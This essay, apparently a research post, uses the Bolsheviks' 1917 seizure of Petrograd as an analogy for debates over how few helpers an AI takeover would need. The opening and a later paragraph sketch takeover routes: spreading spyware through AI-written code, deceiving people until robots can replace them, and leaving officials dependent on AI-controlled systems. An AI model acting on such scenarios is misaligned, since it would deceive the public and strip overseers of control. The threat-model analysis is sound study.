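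The essay also answers the objection that even Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon never fully took over because other people still constrained them. It replies that such rulers had enough power to have weapons and infrastructure built, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, and that an AI would need no more than this to do without its human helpers. But the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in 1949, almost thirty-two years after the October Revolution, so the example shows what a regime can do after holding power for a generation and is not evidence that holding power is easy.

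The writer also suggests that modern AI should reduce disobedience among subordinates, because it makes it possible to watch people far more closely. If an AI could monitor every official, it would need fewer loyal people to supervise the rest. An AI might also start with one person, such as the head of an AI company. Since AI models write code that runs almost everywhere, a company under an AI's influence could distribute spyware on a vast scale. This would give the AI information and access, but it would still need people to grow food and run power stations.

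A reader of the essay raised this problem, asking what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade people but could not run civilisation without them. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could run things without people, and only then take over. In this scenario people cooperate for reasons of their own, and by the time they want to stop, the AI no longer needs them. That would avoid the argument from obedience, but the AI would have to keep up the deception until the robots were built. The Bolsheviks won peasant support by accepting the land seizures, but lost much of it when they requisitioned grain.

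The essay's readers also disagreed about who would resist. One expected that if AI gave many people the same persuasive skill, more of them would compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. Another thought the owners of the most expensive machinery might use it to concentrate power. In Russia the Bolsheviks' opponents also had machine-guns and telegraphs, but they did not act together.

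### The reply that the Bolsheviks won

Sceptics have to explain why the Bolsheviks succeeded from such a small start. Before the seizure, socialist critics writing in the newspaper *Novaya Zhizn* predicted that the workers could not take over the machinery of the state or make it run. Lenin (1917), in *Can the Bolsheviks Retain State Power?*, answered that 130,000 landowners had governed 150 million people since 1905, so the 240,000 members of the Bolshevik party could do it too. That is one ruler for about 1,150 people under the landowners and one for 625 under the Bolsheviks. The 240,000 was the inflated congress figure, but Shishkin's 177,000 still gives one for about 850. After the seizure Lenin added a foreword saying that the question now needed an answer "by deeds, not words", and by the end of 1922 the party had shown that it could keep power.

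Holding the capital helped the Bolsheviks recruit a larger force. In another letter of September 1917, *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power*, Lenin (1917) argued that the party's majority in the two chief cities was large enough "to gain and retain power", because a Bolshevik government would at once propose peace and give the peasants land. An opposition party could only promise these things. Lenin also expected to take over the banks by a single decree, since the ordinary clerks who did the work could go on doing it. The Bolsheviks also gained the centre of the railway network and much of the arms industry, while their main rivals had to fight from the edges of the country. On this account the small number still matters, because a group needs that many people to reach a position from which it can recruit many more.

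But Kerensky's government had the same city, banks and railways, and lost nearly all its support. The Paris Commune held a capital too, and Trotsky attributed its defeat partly to the provinces, which did not support it and in part betrayed it. So a capital is valuable to a group with something to offer the rest of the country. The Bolsheviks could offer peace and land, and they had the soviets, which already existed in much of the country.

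Lenin also left out of his calculation the officials, police and soldiers through whom the landowners had ruled. In the same pamphlet he insisted that the workers could not simply take over this apparatus but would have to smash it and replace it with the soviets. He therefore expected his 240,000 party members to govern with the help of many more people. He expected several hundred capitalists in all of Russia to resist, or several thousand at most, and proposed assigning ten or even a hundred supervisors to each, but the party ended up needing an army of several million.

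As the Bolsheviks grew from a small group into a large one, they depended at every stage on people who might have refused to join or fought for someone else. An AI that took power in the same way would face the same risk, for years if the Russian case is any guide. It could avoid that risk only if machines did the work that the Bolsheviks needed recruits for.

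## The view that the government had already lost the state

On a third view, Russia hardly had a working government by October 1917, though both earlier arguments assume that the Bolsheviks took power from one. The Bolsheviks needed few people because the old authority had already dissolved and a mass movement had formed against what remained of it. If so, October does not show how many people it takes to overthrow a state that still functions. The civil war is also weak evidence of how hard it is to rule a captured state, because the Bolsheviks inherited little police or provincial administration and had to build their own while fighting.

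Some people in Petrograd held this view at the time. In 1917 the American journalist Rheta Childe Dorr watched young men march past her hotel with a banner demanding all power to the soviet. As Jacobin's *From February to October* (2017) retells it, she asked the hotel's commissionaire what the soviet was, and he answered that it was "the only government we have in Russia now".

### Coup or revolution

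Historians have argued for decades about whether October was a coup. Richard Pipes of Harvard made the best-known case that it was. In *The Russian Revolution* (1990) he called it the "capture of governmental power by a small minority" (quoted in Time magazine). He thought the Bolsheviks used the soviets as cover. In his view, the Second Congress of Soviets, which approved Lenin's government, was "a hand-picked body, filled with their adherents and allies", according to the web history *Lenin and the First Communist Revolutions, IV*. He blamed the moderate socialists who ran the soviets' national executive for agreeing to take part in the congress.

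Much of his evidence is counts of the party's supporters. The LP Mises Caucus (2020), a libertarian group that shares his hostility to communism, reproduces some of them. The Bolsheviks had 105 seats at the soviet congress in June, against 285 for the Socialist Revolutionaries and 248 for the Mensheviks. Only 5.3 per cent of Russia's industrial workers belonged to the party on the eve of the seizure. Neither figure is a good measure of support in October. Opinion moved quickly after June. The revolutionary writer Victor Serge described local elections in which the combined vote of the Socialist Revolutionaries and Mensheviks fell from 70 per cent to 18. Membership is also a poor measure of support, because the party had about 350,000 members at the end of October, by Shishkin's estimate, but won some 10.7 million votes in the elections to the Constituent Assembly soon afterwards, about thirty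 for each member.

Those elections are better evidence for Pipes in another way, because the Bolsheviks already controlled the central government and still took 24 per cent of the vote, against 40.4 per cent for the Socialist Revolutionaries.

Pipes did not think the Bolsheviks had overthrown a strong state. In *Reflections on the Russian Revolution* (1994), he wrote that the tsarist empire was held together only by "mechanical links provided by the bureaucracy, police, and army", without common loyalties or strong economic interests to unite it. In his account, the state collapsed with the fall of the tsar. Peasants seized land, soldiers deserted to get a share of it, workers took control of factories and national minorities pressed for self-rule. By the autumn, these groups, each pursuing its own aims, had together produced "a state of anarchy". According to Publishers Weekly's review of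 *The Russian Revolution*, he also blamed Kerensky for dissolving the police and the provincial bureaucracy.

Others who call October a coup also accept that the government had already lost the state, so the two views are compatible. The essay *'October'* describes an armed coup against a "defenseless government". A reviewer in The Spectator (1996) wrote that the state apparatus "disintegrated in a matter of days" after the tsar fell, which gave "a handful of professional revolutionaries" their opportunity.

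Alexander Rabinowitch, an American historian of revolutionary Petrograd, rejects the word coup. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power*, he credited the party's success to its "relatively democratic, tolerant, and decentralized structure". Its branches in factories and regiments adapted their appeals to local opinion, and the Central Committee often could not control them. In an interview in Steinberg's *Myths of the October Revolution* (2017), he said that the Bolsheviks never called for all power for themselves and that their supporters wanted "multi-party Soviets".

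Rabinowitch's evidence includes newspapers, party minutes and the resolutions passed by Petrograd's organisations after Kornilov's defeat. In *Hur bolsjevikerna segrade* (2017), an essay on how the Bolsheviks won, he points out that the resolutions differ a good deal in detail, so no single body can have drafted them. Most rejected any further coalition with the propertied classes and favoured a purely socialist government that would end the war. This is good evidence about politically active people in the capital, but weaker evidence about the rest of Russia, which the election covered. The resolutions and the election results are fairly consistent, since the Russian socialist parties together won more than two-thirds of the national vote, though most of their voters did not choose the Bolsheviks.

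It is harder to tell how far the party led its supporters and how far it followed them. Steve Smith, in *Year One in Petrograd*, admired Rabinowitch's detail but found the claim that the party "followed its constituency rather than the other way round" more contentious. A sceptical reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued that Lenin always meant to seize power without any "democratic pantomime", and that Trotsky and others opposed him because they saw how far his aims were from those of the masses. This is compatible with much of what Rabinowitch found, since a party can be open and responsive to its followers while its leader wants something they have not asked for.

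Soviet historians described a popular armed rising under a highly disciplined party, with Lenin as its brilliant guide. Their account goes back to Lenin's proclamation for the Second Congress, which claimed the backing of "the will of the vast majority of the workers, soldiers and peasants" (quoted in Hallward 2024, *Lenin and the Demands of 1917*). A committee that the Socialist Revolutionaries and other opponents formed in response called the seizure a dictatorship "directed against the will of the proletariat". If the proclamation meant that a majority supported Bolshevik rule, the election result disproves it. It is more defensible as a claim about support for soviet power in general, and Lenin had good reason not to separate the two. Soviet historians and Pipes both describe the party as tightly run, which Rabinowitch disputes.

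Stephen Kotkin distinguishes the peasants' revolution from the socialist one in the cities. He told Patel that the peasants "had their own revolution in 1917 and 1918", which was not about Lenin or any socialist party. They turned on the old order to get land for themselves, he said, and had no wish "to bring communists to power". Their radicalism nevertheless allowed socialists in the cities to gain and hold power, since it also removed the army that might have stopped them. Lenin's decree on land, issued straight after the seizure, recognised what the peasants were already doing.

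Kotkin and Pipes disagree about the peasants. Pipes wrote that on the eve of the revolution they owned nine-tenths of the country's agricultural land, and that the masses "neither needed nor desired a revolution". Kotkin described people with no land, or with so little that bad weather could bring them close to starvation. Both descriptions could be accurate, since peasants made up about 80 per cent of the population and even nine-tenths of the land, divided among so many households, may have left each with little. But Pipes also said that peasants believed they had a God-given right to the remaining tenth. A class that seizes land across the country wants something close to a revolution, even if it has no interest in the Bolsheviks' version, and Kotkin's account explains this better.

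### The party and the soviets it led

Trotsky described three layers of supporters, ranging from workers loyal to the Bolshevik party itself to people who followed the soviets in spite of the party. These layers help explain why Pipes sees a small minority where Rabinowitch sees a mass movement. Pipes cites party membership, which covers part of the loyal core, while Rabinowitch cites resolutions that record what the wider groups wanted.

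Trotsky supported his division with reports from party organisers. At a meeting in Petrograd on 16 October, Gleb Boky said that workers in one district would come out "at the summons of the Soviet, but not of the party". V. Volodarsky's general impression was that nobody was eager to go into the streets but everyone would appear if the Soviet called. Olga Ravich corrected him, saying that some would also come out for the party. Two days later, delegates from the garrison said their regiments were waiting for the Soviet's summons, and none of them mentioned the party, although Bolsheviks led many of the units. The grenadier regiment would act only on the orders of the Congress of Soviets. In a squad of army truck drivers, the Bolsheviks failed to pass a motion for insurrection, but they then passed one saying that the squad would come out for neither Bolsheviks nor Mensheviks and would carry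 out whatever the Congress demanded.

Trotsky had a stake in this evidence, because working through the Soviet had been his policy. But the organisers had little reason to make it up, since their colleagues were about to risk their lives on their advice. Rabinowitch found that party militants who toured the factories and barracks after 10 October also concluded that ordinary people would not answer a call from the party to revolt before the Congress, which the Bolsheviks had been describing as the highest authority in revolutionary Russia.

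Pipes was therefore right that the soviets served as a cover. Trotsky himself wrote that "a revolutionary party is interested in legal coverings" and that an attacker nearly always wants to appear to be defending. Lenin's loyalty to the soviets was conditional from the start. In April he wrote that his party would favour giving them power "only when the Soviets of Workers' and Soldiers' Deputies adopt our policy", and in July, after the Petrograd Soviet had sided with the moderates, he had the party drop the slogan for a few weeks. But the cover was useful only because soldiers and workers already saw the soviets, and no longer the cabinet, as legitimate. The organisers' evidence suggests that a group calling out the same regiments in its own name would have got a much smaller response.

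Using the soviets took time. Trotsky compared the party, the soviets and the masses to three cog-wheels. The small party wheel might break its teeth if it tried to turn the huge wheel of the masses directly, so it had to turn the soviets first, and "what was gained in mass was lost in speed". The Petrograd Soviet resolved on 9 October to create the Military Revolutionary Committee but did not do so until the 20th.

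### Why the leaders disagreed about a government that was finished

The Bolsheviks found the decision to seize power hard, which is odd if the government was already powerless. In mid-September Lenin wanted to surround the Petrograd theatre where the Democratic Conference was meeting and arrest the delegates, many of them moderate socialists who were discussing the make-up of the next government. The Central Committee unanimously rejected his demand for an immediate rising. On 10 October, with Lenin present, it voted 10 to 2 to put an armed rising on the agenda, according to Siegelbaum's *Bolsheviks Seize Power*. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, both among Lenin's oldest colleagues, voted against.

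Zinoviev and Kamenev set out their reasons in a letter to party organisations the next day. They expected the party to win a third or more of the seats in the Constituent Assembly, which together with the soviets would let it force its programme on the government without a rising. They also saw no sign that Petrograd's workers and soldiers were eager to fight in the streets. They were too hopeful about the election, but Volodarsky's report five days later supports their view of the workers and soldiers. Zinoviev also asked for a meeting with the Bolshevik delegates to the Congress before any rising. Trotsky thought he was counting on the provincial delegates to oppose the Central Committee.

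The two then made their dissent public. Kerensky's government now had word from inside the party that an uprising was under discussion, but it still took no decisive measures. Siegelbaum attributes this to overconfidence and isolation. The government's inaction is some of the strongest evidence that it had already lost control of the state. The whole city was also discussing the plan, which was unusual for a conspiracy.

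Some of the hesitation came from fear that the government could still fight. The Bolsheviks had seen it recover after the July Days, and Trotsky thought the workers and soldiers had grown cautious because they had "badly burnt themselves once". Serge records that government troops put down the soviet in Tashkent, in central Asia, after it took power on 20 September. Some of the militants who toured Petrograd's barracks in October wanted to postpone the rising until the party was better prepared.

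Lenin feared delay more because of who would replace Kerensky than because of Kerensky himself. Siegelbaum explains that the swing to the left after the Kornilov affair strengthened the radical wings of the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries as well as the Bolsheviks. Those radicals wanted a coalition of all the socialist parties, and so did most Bolsheviks, who expected the Congress to create one. Lenin called waiting for it "a childish toying with formalities" and wanted the government to fall before the delegates met. In his October pamphlet, he wrote "If you are afraid of wolves don't go into the forest" in reply to critics who warned that the situation was too complicated for a seizure.

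On the night of 24 October, hours before the Congress was due to open, the Military Revolutionary Committee began its armed action. The Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries walked out of the Congress in protest, and the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who stayed, refused to join a cabinet. Rabinowitch said this allowed the Bolsheviks to take power alone. The historian Robert V. Daniels had argued that the timing removed a real chance of a coalition, and Rabinowitch's study of the delegates' political allegiances supports him. The study also counts against the claim that the Bolsheviks had simply packed the Congress, since many of their leaders expected it to vote for a government they would have to share.

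Rabinowitch adds that Lenin could not have launched the rising much earlier. The Military Revolutionary Committee first took command of nearly the whole garrison without firing a shot, claiming to protect the revolution. Armed action became practical only when Kerensky struck back, beginning with the Bolsheviks' printing press, and so seemed to confirm that the soviets were in danger. Rabinowitch believes a rising in mid-September would have failed, while Trotsky thought the party could have hoped to take and keep power from about that date until December. If Rabinowitch is right, the government's weakness was not enough, since it was already very weak in September. The Bolsheviks also needed to act in the soviets' name and against an apparent threat to them.

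### Whether another party could have done it

General Kornilov's revolt is the best test of this view, because he moved against the same government two months earlier with troops he had chosen for their reliability. The Kadets, the main liberal party, refused to back Kerensky against him, and for a short time nothing seemed able to keep his men out of the capital. Then, as Rabinowitch describes, railway workers stopped the trains and cut Kornilov's communications with his troops, while delegations from Petrograd and nearby towns persuaded the soldiers to give up the advance. The revolt ended within days without a shot. Kerensky's government could hardly defend itself, but railway workers and soldiers could decide who replaced it and would not let a general do so.

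Other socialists would probably have been accepted in power. The Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries led the main soviets until September and could have claimed power in their name with wider support than the Bolsheviks ever had, but chose to support the cabinet. After Kornilov's defeat, most of Petrograd's organisations asked for a socialist coalition. Kotkin's view, as Patel put it to him, is that some kind of leftist revolution was inevitable in 1917 but the Bolshevik one was not. The Bolsheviks stood out less for their ability to topple Kerensky than for Lenin's determination to do it before a coalition could form.

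### How the target's condition changes the lesson

Rabinowitch told Steinberg that anyone who sees October as a coup will draw a very different lesson from it than someone who sees a major revolution. For analogies with AI takeover, the view that the government had already lost the state implies that the number of people needed for a seizure depends on how far the target has already decayed. Trotsky pointed out that the February and October revolutions took place in the same city, with the same social groups and the same garrison. Bringing down the tsar took something close to a general strike and a mutiny, but eight months later the Bolsheviks did not need such crowds.

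Evidence of the government's decay predates its fall, so the claim need not rest on the circular argument that the government must have been weak because it fell easily. After the July Days Kerensky announced one repressive measure after another, and Rabinowitch found that none of them was fully carried out. The government could not stop the land seizures or move its own regiments to the front, and it had to ask the Soviet for help against Kornilov. An observer could have listed all this in September, but could not have predicted from it which party would win.

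War, hunger and the collapse of the monarchy caused most of the state's decay, but the Bolsheviks, who benefited from it, also contributed. They spent months persuading soldiers not to obey orders, and their committee took control of the garrison from the government in the last days before the rising. A count of the people who occupied buildings on 24 and 25 October therefore leaves out much of the work of taking power.

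On this view, a small force was able to take Petrograd in October because the government had already lost control, so the case doesn't show that a small force could take over a state whose police, army and officials still follow orders. Anyone who uses it to argue about AI has to argue either that the target government would already be as weak as Kerensky's or that the AI could make it so. Even without mutiny, hunger or unrest in the streets, a government might lose control of its own orders if its officials came to depend on systems the AI controlled.

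## How many people took Petrograd, and who stood aside

All sides of the argument agree that a small force captured Petrograd, but few of them say how small. Trotsky, who directed the seizure, gave several figures in *The History of the Russian Revolution*. The lowest is a few thousand Red Guards, who were armed factory workers, plus some sailors and soldiers. The highest is "hundreds of thousands of workers and soldiers". He was counting different people over different periods, so the figures are hard to use without knowing what those people did.

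### The struggle for the garrison

The crisis began when the government tried to send the garrison away. On 5 October Kerensky told Polkovnikov, the commander of the Petrograd Military District, to prepare his troops for the front, according to Rabinowitch's essay *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*. The Germans were advancing in the Baltic, but Russian commanders do not seem to have expected an early attack on the capital. Rabinowitch thinks the government welcomed the threat as an excuse to get rid of its most unruly soldiers, and the soldiers thought so too. Regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July now demanded power for the soviets. Even the units the government trusted most, such as the Cossacks, either declared themselves neutral or sided with the Soviet.

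The MRC came out of this dispute. Mark Broido, a Menshevik, asked the soldiers to get ready to leave, but also proposed that a committee of the Soviet draw up a plan for defending the city that people would trust. The Bolsheviks took the idea over. The committee had about 66 members, including Left Socialist Revolutionaries and anarchists, and the Bolsheviks chose a young Left Socialist Revolutionary, P. E. Lazimir, as its first chairman so that it would not look like a party body. By the time it started work on 20 October, Trotsky and the leaders of the Military Organisation, the Bolsheviks' branch in the armed forces, effectively controlled it.

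From 20 to 22 October the MRC replaced the government's commissars in the main regiments and arms depots with its own. Many of the new commissars were young officers who had been in prison since July, and almost every unit welcomed them. On the evening of 21 October the committee asked Polkovnikov for the right to approve his orders to the troops. When he refused, the committee persuaded nearly the whole garrison to treat any order it had not countersigned as invalid. On 23 October the committee won over most of the soldiers in the Peter and Paul Fortress. The fortress had an arsenal and faced the Winter Palace, the seat of the government, across the Neva.

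The Soviet had long influenced how the government used the garrison, so the countersignature partly confirmed an existing practice. But the Soviet's moderate leaders had rarely questioned military orders, and people who wanted to overthrow the government now held the veto. Rabinowitch thinks Trotsky was nearly right to say that the uprising was largely settled at this point.

A few hours before the government struck, the committee backed away from an armed confrontation and accepted terms that Polkovnikov's staff had offered. Rabinowitch (1976), in *Bolsjevikerna kommer till makten*, the Swedish edition of *The Bolsheviks Come to Power*, explains that the committee feared losing much of its support.

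### 24 October: the raid on the press

At half past five in the morning a government commissar and a detachment of officer cadets entered the Bolsheviks' printing works, smashed the plates and sealed the building. Two workers ran to the Smolny Institute, where the Soviet and the MRC had their offices. Trotsky ordered out a company of the Litovsky Regiment and a nearby battalion of engineers. At about nine o'clock soldiers with machine-guns overpowered the militiamen on guard and broke the seals, and the newspaper came out a few hours late.

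The MRC warned every regiment that the Soviet was in danger and told them to prepare for battle and wait for instructions. Some of its members wanted to start an uprising at once. Most, including Trotsky, preferred a firm but limited response, and that afternoon Stalin told Bolshevik delegates to the Congress of Soviets that the Central Committee wanted to gather its forces first. Trotsky told them that sending armed troops to reopen a newspaper was self-defence. In his history he says such talk was a cover and the plan had always been to take power before the Congress met. Rabinowitch finds that the Central Committee never seriously discussed taking power before the Congress on the 24th. His account is safer because it rests on what people said and wrote at the time, although people planning an uprising would have had reason to say little about it in public.

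Kerensky spent the day giving orders that almost nobody carried out. He dismissed the MRC's commissars and forbade the troops to leave their barracks without permission. The authorities disconnected Smolny's telephones, told the cruiser *Aurora* to put to sea, and had cadets raise the bridges over the Neva to cut off the workers' districts. Armed workers and soldiers went to the bridges and argued with the guards and threatened them until they gave way. The *Aurora*, with a crew of more than 500, stayed in the river. When the commander refused to take the ship up to the Nikolaevsky Bridge, the sailors put him and his officers under what Trotsky calls a symbolic arrest, and he then complied. The cadets had left by the time the ship arrived, and the sailors lowered the bridge themselves. After a commissar from the Keksgolm Regiment visited the telephone exchange, the staff reconnected Smolny.

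The capture of the telegraph office best illustrates the method. The MRC appointed an old revolutionary, Pestkovsky, as its commissar there. When he asked how he was supposed to take it over, his colleagues told him that the Keksgolm Regiment already supplied the sentries and was on their side. Two of its soldiers stood by the switchboard with rifles while Pestkovsky came to an arrangement with the officials, who were hostile and included no Bolsheviks. Only three people confronted the officials, but the capture depended on the loyalty of thousands.

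The allegiance of one unit in the Peter and Paul Fortress was still in doubt. It was a bicycle battalion that the government had brought from the front in July to suppress the Bolsheviks. At four in the afternoon its men met in a nearby circus building to hear speakers from both sides, and all but thirty voted for Trotsky's resolution. Other men of the battalion, who had guarded the Winter Palace since July, now left it, and the government had to rely mainly on cadets.

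### The night of 24 to 25 October

The main operation began at two in the morning. Small parties of soldiers, usually with armed workers or sailors among them and a commissar in charge, went to the railway stations, the power station, the waterworks, the food stores and the big printing works. A company of engineers took the Nikolaevsky railway station in less than fifteen minutes because the government's guards disappeared into the dark. Their battalion also sent fifty men to the food warehouses and twenty-one to the power station.

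At seven o'clock a company of the Keksgolm Regiment took the telephone exchange. The insurgents had expected strong defences there but met no resistance, and they could now cut off the telephones of the palace and the military headquarters. At about the same time, about forty sailors occupied the State Bank, although a squad of the Semenovsky Guards was in the building. Polkovnikov had already reported to his superiors that there were no street disorders but "a regulated seizure of institutions", and that the cadets' patrols were surrendering. Another general wrote that the government seemed to be living in the capital of a hostile state.

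At ten in the morning the MRC announced that it had overthrown the government, although most of the ministers were still free. Around noon soldiers and sailors entered the Mariinsky Palace and told the Pre-Parliament, an advisory assembly the government had set up that autumn, to go home. The members filed out past two rows of armed soldiers, who arrested none of them.

The government's side made one real attempt to recover a building. Vladimir Stankevich, the chief commissar at army headquarters, led half a company of engineering cadets to the telephone exchange, with strict orders not to open fire. The sailors inside could have shot them through the windows but did not. Three armoured cars arrived, the two sides tried to frighten each other, and Stankevich negotiated a safe retreat. Red Guards and soldiers surrounded and disarmed another half-company from the same school, also without a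 fight.

### Kerensky's search for troops

Through that night Kerensky appealed to everyone who might have soldiers. Officers claiming to speak for the three Cossack regiments in the city assured him that the Cossacks would do their duty if he made no more concessions to the Soviet. The regiments wanted machine-guns, armoured cars and above all infantry before they would come out, and Kerensky promised them infantry he did not have. For hours afterwards the Cossacks reported that they were about to saddle their horses. He also telephoned his own party, the Socialist Revolutionaries, to ask for their fighting squads, but none came.

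He also asked army headquarters and the Northern Front for loyal regiments. Some units refused at once, and pro-Soviet troops stopped others on the way. Rabinowitch writes that most of the soldiers who did set out from the front promised to support the MRC once they heard what the dispute was about. A bicycle battalion stopped at a station outside the city and telegraphed the Petrograd Soviet to ask why it had been summoned. The MRC replied with greetings, and the battalion's delegates were at Smolny the same day, while the government was still looking for the unit.

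Dr Feit, a member of the Socialist Revolutionaries' Central Committee, later testified that reliable sources would tell him a regiment was ready to help, but when he telephoned the barracks, the soldiers refused. He thought their mood had changed with astonishing speed. Trotsky thought it had been the same all along and the government's friends were only now finding out. Trotsky's view is more convincing, because most of the regiments had already agreed to ignore orders that the MRC had not signed.

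On the morning of the 25th Kerensky drove out of the city to look for troops at the front, with an American embassy car behind him. Red Guards on the road did not shoot.

### The Winter Palace

The MRC had meant to take the palace during the night, along with the other buildings. Instead its commanders planned to surround the whole district with troops, supported by ships and by artillery in the fortress. They promised success by noon, then by three o'clock, then by six, and finally stopped giving times. Some units had the wrong directions, and others waited for armoured cars. About 5,000 sailors and soldiers were coming by ship from Kronstadt, but the MRC had summoned them too late to take part that night.

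The delay allowed two squadrons of Cossacks to get in during the afternoon, followed by forty disabled veterans. But the defenders were already losing heart. The cadets had hardly any food, because the insurgents had seized a lorry full of bread. When the ministers came to encourage them, the cadets heckled, but they agreed to stay in return for proper leadership and honest information about what was happening.

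Early in the evening the insurgents finished surrounding the palace, and the ministers ignored an ultimatum. The garrison then shrank steadily. Most of the artillery cadets left with four of their six guns, on instructions from the head of their school. A patrol of the Pavlovsky Regiment disarmed them in the street, and the insurgents turned two of the guns on the palace. The Cossacks left at about nine, through an exit the defenders had not known about. Bolshevik agitators had been coming in the same way to tell the cadets that resistance was useless. A company of women soldiers went out to rescue a general they believed was under arrest, but they came under fire and most of them surrendered.

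The bombardment was as badly organised as the encirclement. The signal was to be a red lantern on the fortress flagpole, but nobody had one. The fortress gunners said their guns were rusty and had no oil, which Trotsky took for an excuse to avoid firing. After two sailors replaced them, the *Aurora* fired a blank round and the fortress fired thirty-five live ones over one and a half to two hours. Two hit the palace and damaged some plaster. Trotsky suspected the sailors of deliberately aiming high. This is possible, since the palace is very large and stood directly across the river.

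Hundreds of attackers finally came in through the main entrance. The cadets had heard that members of the city duma, the municipal council, were marching to the rescue with a crowd of citizens, and at first they mistook the attackers for the duma's party. The marchers, three or four hundred politicians, had already turned back after meeting a line of armed sailors on the Nevsky Prospect, the main avenue. Inside the palace the two sides were soon so mixed together that neither could safely use its rifles and grenades. At 2:10 a.m. on 26 October, Vladimir Antonov-Ovseenko, one of the commanders of the siege, arrested the ministers in the name of the MRC. His men walked them to the fortress through a crowd that wanted to shoot them, and Red Guards held the crowd back. The officers and cadets went free after promising not to fight the new government, but few of them kept the promise.

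Very few people died. On the afternoon of the 25th, before the fighting at the palace, Trotsky told the Petrograd Soviet that he did not know of a single casualty. He says that the firing that evening hit "only a few individuals", but gives no exact number. Pavel Miliukov, the Kadet leader, wrote in his history that some of the women soldiers died under fire and that the victors raped and executed others. Trotsky denied any executions or assaults. Both men were partisans, but mass executions seem unlikely because the other defenders were released. Away from the palace, the trams ran, theatres stayed open, and the bass Fyodor Chaliapin sang in *Don Carlos*.

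### The numbers

| Group | Time | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Guards in action | Night of 24 to 25 October | A few thousand | Trotsky |
| Sailors in action | Same night | 2,000 to 3,000 | Trotsky |
| Sailors, with later arrivals | 25 October | About three times as many | Trotsky |
| Soldiers in action | Night of 24 to 25 October | About 20 infantry companies | Trotsky |
| All who took part in armed operations | 2 a.m. on the 25th to 2 a.m. on the 26th | 25,000 to 30,000 at most | Trotsky |
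| Whole garrison, city and surroundings | February 1917 | 215,000 to 300,000 | Rabinowitch |
| Whole garrison, city and surroundings | Autumn 1917 | Perhaps 150,000 | Rabinowitch |
| Whole garrison, city and surroundings | October 1917 | 200,000 | Trotsky |
| Forces gathered at the palace | 24 October | About 2,400 | Rabinowitch |
| Palace defenders at their peak | 25 October | 1,500 to 2,000 | Trotsky |
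| Palace defenders near the end | Night of 25 to 26 October | 1,000, perhaps far fewer | Trotsky |

None of these is an exact count. Trotsky admits that nobody counted the insurgents and that the reserves merged into the garrison as a whole. Rabinowitch's garrison figures vary because units kept moving to and from the front and because writers disagree about which suburbs to include. Rabinowitch's palace figure is the most detailed, with about 2,000 cadets from the officers' schools, 134 officers, 68 artillery cadets and just under 200 women soldiers. Kerensky used some of them to guard bridges, stations and offices, which may be why Trotsky's figure for the next day is lower.

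The estimates of the number of insurgents are fairly easy to reconcile because they cover different periods and groups. Twenty companies made 4,000 soldiers if each had 200 men, which is a guess. Adding the sailors and a few thousand Red Guards gives about 10,000 people for the night when the insurgents took the stations, the exchange and the bank. Trotsky's 25,000 to 30,000, about one per cent of Petrograd's 2.7 million people, covers the period up to the fall of the palace, so it includes the Kronstadt force and the units surrounding the square. His "hundreds of thousands" counts from 9 October and includes everyone who resisted the transfer of the garrison to the front. That figure is a reasonable measure of how many people had stopped obeying the government, but not of how many fought in the rising.

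Pipes's description of October as the work of a small minority is compatible with Trotsky's figures for the 25th. Pipes and Trotsky disagreed about how much support that minority had.

Even 25,000 people were probably more than the job required. Trotsky thought a surprise attack in the early hours of the 25th, when only the usual detachment of cadets was on duty, would almost certainly have taken the palace. The commanders overestimated the defenders and kept gathering men until they had too many to direct.

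### Why so few were enough

On 24 October both the government and the MRC ordered the garrison not to leave its barracks without permission. Polkovnikov meant to prevent a rising, but the order didn't help the government, which needed soldiers to defend the exchange, the stations and the bank. The MRC mostly needed soldiers to do nothing. It could draw individual companies and squads from regiments that favoured it and leave the rest of the garrison in barracks.

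Most soldiers did not want to do more. Rabinowitch estimates that only a fairly small percentage of the men in each regiment were politically active in September, and he describes the garrison as "more an unstable mob" than a disciplined guard. Its main concern was to stay away from the front. Only eight of the nineteen district representatives who reported to the Bolsheviks' city committee on 15 October thought that people were ready to act at once. A leader of the Military Organisation said at the meeting that the workers had no fighting spirit and that the soldiers were even worse. But he, like other organisers, expected the garrison to answer a call from the Soviet.

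This lack of enthusiasm did little harm because the rising needed only a few thousand willing people and an indifferent garrison, not crowds in the streets. A Red Guard organiser named Malakhovsky later wrote that the armed workers, and not the half-passive soldiers, had taken the government's buildings and led the fighting. Trotsky accepted this, but replied that the workers could walk in only because the garrison "supported or at least did not hinder them". The sentries at the telegraph office actively supported the rising, while the Semenovsky squad at the State Bank stood aside.

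The soldiers who stood aside would not have been much use to the Bolsheviks in a battle either. Rabinowitch notes that the sailors and Red Guards proved more reliable than the garrison in the fighting to keep power. He also thinks it is not at all certain that the Bolsheviks could have taken the city against a few well-armed and disciplined units. Sokolov, a Socialist Revolutionary on the losing side, held a similar view, writing that one or two loyal regiments could have held the garrison. On this evidence, the insurgents beat a government with almost no army, so their victory does not show whether they could have beaten one with a few good regiments.

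### How weakly the Bolsheviks guarded their headquarters

The Menshevik memoirist Nikolai Sukhanov is a useful witness because he opposed the seizure and had no reason to misstate the government's chances. He thought the organisers had been careless. By his account, they did not bring up enough armed men to make the defence of Smolny look serious until the afternoon and evening of the 24th. He believed that on the 23rd and the following night, "a good detachment of 500 men" could have captured the building and everyone in it.

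Trotsky conceded much of this. He agreed that on the 23rd Smolny was little better defended than the Winter Palace, and that the MRC should have taken precautions some days earlier. But he asked where the government would have found 500 reliable men, given that the military schools were divided and the Cossacks would not come out. He added that the first shots would have brought tens of thousands of armed and half-armed people running. Lenin was hiding elsewhere, and each district had its own headquarters, so the rising could have continued without the MRC.

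The government did have 500 men, if Rabinowitch's count of about 2,000 cadets is right, but most of them seem to have reached the palace only on the 24th, when machine-guns were arriving at Smolny. They were also poorly suited to an assault. Early on the 25th a delegation of cadets told Kerensky that they would do their duty only if there was hope of reinforcements. A few hours earlier Polkovnikov had proposed an immediate expedition to seize Smolny. Kerensky agreed but could not make out which troops Polkovnikov meant to use, and the expedition never took place.

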